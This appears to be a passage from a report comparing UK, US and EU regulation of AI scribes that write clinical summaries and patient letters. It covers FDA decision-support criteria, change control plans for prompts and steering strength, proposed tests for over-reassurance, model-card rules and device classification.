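The last item could help with the fourth test of dependable control, which requires results to hold when the model changes. A hospital could use such a contract to test the supplier's new model before switching to it. The third item would cover a new "put urgent findings first" setting. A warmer tone might not trigger a review, because the change probably wouldn't affect the product's legal status, so the hospital would have to treat it as a safety question instead.

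The letter asks for "appropriate clinical safety" processes but doesn't name DCB0129 or DCB0160. It also doesn't specify how many drafts boards should check or which errors they should look for.

Workshop participants suggested, as another safeguard, that a manufacturer could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why its product is not a device and how it prevents the product from taking on medical functions. This would help a hospital judge a new setting, but it would be voluntary, and the MHRA could not enforce it.

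### The National Commission's recommendations

On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations in *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), the commission's central conclusion is that regulation must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system.

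The trade publication HTN's summary of the proposals, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, includes no recommendation specifically for generative tools outside device law. The closest is a proposal to update the definition of a medical device to clarify when software qualifies. Depending on the wording, a new definition could bring scribes that summarize back under device law or confirm that they are outside it.

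The commission also found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits. Some may need more oversight before hospitals use them. The NHS used to require Class I registration for scribes, so this finding complicates the case for returning to that requirement.

Other proposals could help with scribes whatever their status. The commission wants manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and regulators to share responsibility for safety, with contracts that state who controls which risks. It says frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight" of making AI safe after a hospital has adopted it. A contract could make a scribe's supplier responsible for testing whether a tone setting keeps statements of doubt, instead of leaving each doctor to notice when they are missing.

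But the proposals for more regular performance reports concern medical devices. A manufacturer whose scribe only summarizes would have no obvious duty to report that a new model omits more follow-up plans than the old one. The MHRA had recommended in June that the health system consider a consistent approach to products that face few or no device requirements, with clear accountability for their use. That recommendation is more relevant to these scribes, but it doesn't specify any rules.

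The UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026. *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out initial priorities and next steps. Accepting a proposal to update a legal definition does not change the definition. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the next phase of the AI Airlock, which will focus on monitoring AI-enabled medical devices and managing them safely after they enter use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Scribes that only summarize for a clinician are no longer classed as AI-enabled medical devices.

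## American and European rules on AI-written summaries

In Great Britain, the legal status of an AI scribe depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states. In the United States, regulation also depends on who receives the software's advice, so software can be exempt when it gives a recommendation to a doctor but regulated when it gives the same recommendation to a patient. In the European Union, medical software that informs treatment decisions needs outside certification, and the AI Act will add requirements.

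### Four conditions for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as the law firm Cooley explains in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January 2026. It replaced a version issued on 6 January and made only a minor correction to it. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions come from the law itself, and software has to meet all of them:

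1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analyzing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
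4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional doesn't primarily rely on them.

The condition about images distinguishes summarizing a scan report from reading the scan. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so software that summarizes "7 mm lung nodule, likely benign" can still qualify, but software that measures the nodule on the CT images can't. The models in the earlier steering experiments that write reports directly from chest X-rays would therefore fail this condition.

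FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that can qualify, but the software in its examples does less than a language model that drafts a whole letter. One program recommends assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment. Another gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a professional assemble discharge papers after an operation. A third program, described elsewhere in the guidance, turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional revises and finalizes. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this third program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

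The guidance also allows software that gives doctors a prioritized list of treatment options or a list of possible next steps. A setting that puts important findings first may therefore carry less legal risk in the United States than in Great Britain. This is an inference, because ranking treatments is not quite the same as ranking findings in a letter.

It would not apply to critical, time-sensitive decisions, because FDA assumes the professional won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid enforcement, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device. So is software that analyzes a record for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alert. A repeat CT in six months isn't time-sensitive in this sense.

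The agency is concerned about automation bias, which it says can lead a doctor to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because nothing prompted them to. The second error occurs if a summary omits the repeat CT and the family doctor never books it. A doctor may have only 30 seconds to check the letter even when the decision has a six-month deadline, so the urgency of the decision is a poor guide to how carefully anyone reviews the draft.

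To support independent review, FDA recommends describing how the software works, what data it uses and how the developer validated it. It also recommends that the output identify missing data. On emphasis, it recommends "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information" to avoid overloading the reader, but the guidance doesn't include a way to check whether the software has prioritized the right facts.

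### Software that advises patients

The exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. According to FDA, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The agency may not always enforce the rules, because it has separate policies for software it considers low-risk. It does intend to regulate some patient software, such as an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose.

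Software that writes discharge letters is harder to classify, because a doctor uses it and a patient reads the result. The closest example in the guidance is software that helps a professional assemble a patient's discharge papers. This example suggests that a doctor's review can keep letter-writing software within the exclusion, although the software in the example gathers instructions without rewriting them.

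A product with no medical purpose could also avoid device law without using this exclusion. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA thinks documentation tools may not be devices. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorized. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by the trade publication MedTech Dive, says most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work.

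### Changing a prompt, a steering strength or a model

If a letter-writing product is a device that reached the market through the usual clearance process, its manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeating this for every software update would be slow, so the FDA also accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, under which it approves certain changes in advance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

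The agency first proposed such plans in 2019, for AI in general. It returned to the subject on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper lists models, prompts and guardrails among the parts of a device that may change over time. The options for handling a change range from the manufacturer recording it in its own quality system to getting the agency's authorization before introducing it.

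The last column of this table is inference, because the agency has not decided which changes need which treatment.

| Change to a letter-writing device | In the discussion paper? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Yes | A change. Fixing a typo might need only an internal record, while "reassure the patient" should need new tests |
| New steering strength λ | Not by name | A change, since it can alter every letter as much as a new prompt can |
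| New underlying model | Yes, including updates by an outside developer | A change, and the one most likely to need full retesting |

The case for counting steering strength is fairly strong. According to Innolitics, the agency wants to evaluate the final device as the manufacturer configures it, rather than the underlying model alone. The steering strength, λ, is part of that configuration, and raising it too far made news summaries less faithful in Braun and colleagues' tests.

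A change plan could deal with this in advance. Suppose a manufacturer wants the option of using any strength between 0.3 and 0.7. The plan might require it to generate letters for 299 old records at each new strength, and to release the setting only if every letter keeps the doses, negations and expressions of doubt. If 1% of letters at that strength lost one of these, the chance that all 299 would pass is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Passing would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the checkers catch every failure and the records resemble those of future patients.

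Changes that the manufacturer didn't make are harder to handle. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the current quality rules require new checks after release when the design changes. But generative AI can change continuously or get worse without any single identifiable change. A hospital's letters might become more reassuring after an outside company updates its model, even if the device manufacturer hasn't changed the prompt. In the discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms.

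There is little practical experience to draw on. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, says that an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 uses a large language model. The two accounts may be compatible, because UpDoc's product converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol. Neither account describes a cleared device that writes free-text summaries.

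### Tests the FDA is considering

The discussion paper also proposes ten areas in which manufacturers might test generative AI devices, several of which are closely related to tone and readability. The descriptions below come from Innolitics, and the last column shows how they apply to steering.

| Area | What testers would look for | Relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing safety problems | Resistance to over-reassurance | Tone |
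| Uncertainty | False confidence | Tone |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language | Readability and tone |
| Robustness | Consistency over repeated runs and rephrased inputs | Whether control is dependable |
| Subgroups | Performance for people with different literacy levels, dialects and backgrounds | Readability |

These would be useful tests for patient letters, especially the one for over-reassurance. None of the ten areas specifically covers which facts a text puts first, although a clinician reviewing the outputs could assess that too.

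The paper also considers whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make directive advice less directive.

According to Lenz, manufacturers are supposed to derive their pass marks from the requirements they set when designing a device, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for generative AI. A manufacturer can't test whether a letter is suitably reassuring until it has defined "suitably reassuring".

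The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells the kind of monitoring software such a policy would require, strongly favors this. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a model on one group of patients. This is a good argument when a product's prompts and models change often, but monitoring detects harm only after patients have received the letters. Lenz says the agency has made similar offers for other devices and been reluctant to follow through.

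None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The next day, American and British officials at a medical technology conference in Boston discussed developing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The discussion did not change any rules, and Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

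### Federal transparency rules and California's disclaimer

A separate federal program certifies health-record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This information, often called a model card, includes who built the tool, its intended use, its known risks and how well it performs. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

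The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the program, finalized a rule on 26 October 2026 that removes both requirements. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule still removes the model cards.

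The old requirements have not ended yet. ONC's new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some of its amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

It is debatable whether the model cards ever covered summaries. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) begins its definition of a predictive tool with technology "intended to support decision-making" that learns relationships from training data. A language model learns from training data, and a family doctor uses a discharge summary to make decisions, but a plain-language letter to a patient fits the definition less well. Even where the requirement applied, a hospital would have learned how the developer validated the tool in general, but probably not how often its letters drop the word "likely". Hospitals can still ask suppliers for this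 information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

California regulates AI-written messages to patients rather than the software that produces them. Under its law AB 3030, in force since January 2025, health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include instructions for contacting a human and a disclaimer that AI generated the message. In a letter or email, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. The law does not cover messages about administrative matters such as appointments and bills.

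The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. This is reasonable if the review works, because the provider has taken responsibility for the text. But if the provider misses an error, the patient has no disclaimer prompting them to check the text again. A disclaimer on every letter, though, would soon become easy to ignore, and it wouldn't tell the patient which sentence to doubt.

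### Device classes and high-risk AI in the European Union

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software also depends on the software's intended purpose. The guidance MDCG 2019-11, which EU device authorities revised in June 2025, helps manufacturers decide whether their software is a device. Software that only stores, archives or transmits data, or runs a simple search, is not a device. Software that does more is a device if it has a medical purpose and acts for the benefit of individual patients.

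Rewriting a letter goes beyond storing or transmitting it, so whether the software is a device depends on whether the rewrite has a medical purpose. Under the guidance, altering how data appear for cosmetic reasons does not readily make software a device, but creating or modifying medical information for a medical purpose can. Changing the font is cosmetic. Replacing "atrial fibrillation" with "an uneven heartbeat" is harder to classify, and the answer could depend on whether the manufacturer intends to make the letter easier to read or to help patients manage their condition.

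If the software is a device, Rule 11 of the regulation determines its class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa, and its class rises with the harm those decisions could cause.

| What the decisions could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
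| Less serious harm | IIa |

Separate provisions cover software that monitors the body, and all other medical software is Class I. As in Great Britain, software above Class I needs outside certification, which in the EU comes from an organization called a notified body.

This also determines whether the AI Act treats the product as high-risk. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, so the category covers AI software in Class IIa and above. Its manufacturer will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. A change that the manufacturer planned and included in the first assessment does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

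The AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for these duties to apply to medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet apply in December 2026, but the Medical Device Regulation does.

### One reassuring letter under both systems

Suppose a company sells software that turns the invented record of the patient with atrial fibrillation into a letter to the patient written in a reassuring tone. The table shows how American and European rules would probably apply to three versions of the product. The FDA and EU columns are inferences.

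| Version | FDA | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the record, and a doctor reviews it | Probably not regulated as a device | No disclaimer | Probably not a device |
| Restates the record and goes straight to the patient | Unclear | Disclaimer and contact details | Probably not a device, unless the company claims a medical purpose |
| Goes straight to the patient and adds the software's own advice on bleeding | Probably a device | Disclaimer and contact details | Probably a device in Class IIa or above, and high-risk under the AI Act |

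In the United States, it is unclear whether the exclusion covers the second version. The exclusion doesn't cover recommendations to patients, but "You need another scan in six months" is the doctor's recommendation, and the software only passes it on. In the EU, removing the doctor's review doesn't by itself give the software a medical purpose.

The third version is easier to classify. It advises a patient on a blood thinner whether to seek help for bleeding, which supports a decision about treatment. A wrong answer could cause serious harm, so the product might be in Class IIb or even Class III in the EU. It would also rank fairly high on the risk scale in the FDA's discussion paper, because it directs a patient towards an action with serious consequences.

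The reassuring tone makes little difference to these results. If the first version includes the sentence "The spot on your lung is harmless", that is an unintended error and probably wouldn't change the product's legal status, just as it wouldn't in Great Britain. In California, the letter needs no disclaimer if a doctor approves it, even if the doctor misses the error.

### What these rules leave unmeasured

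None of these rules sets a reading level for AI-written letters or requires a test of whether patients understand them. The EU requires manufacturers to write a device's instructions in terms that the intended user can readily understand, but this duty does not cover the letters the software writes. The AI Act will require accuracy figures, but these need not include separate counts of omitted negations or omitted statements of uncertainty.

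The closest thing to a rule on tone is the FDA's proposed testing for over-reassurance and false confidence, which would apply only to medical devices. On emphasis, the agency's guidance recommends putting the most relevant information first, but no one has to check the order of facts or compare summaries of the same record for a man and a woman. A company whose product stays outside device law could sell a "reassuring" setting in the American and European markets without counting the letters in which "likely benign" became "benign".
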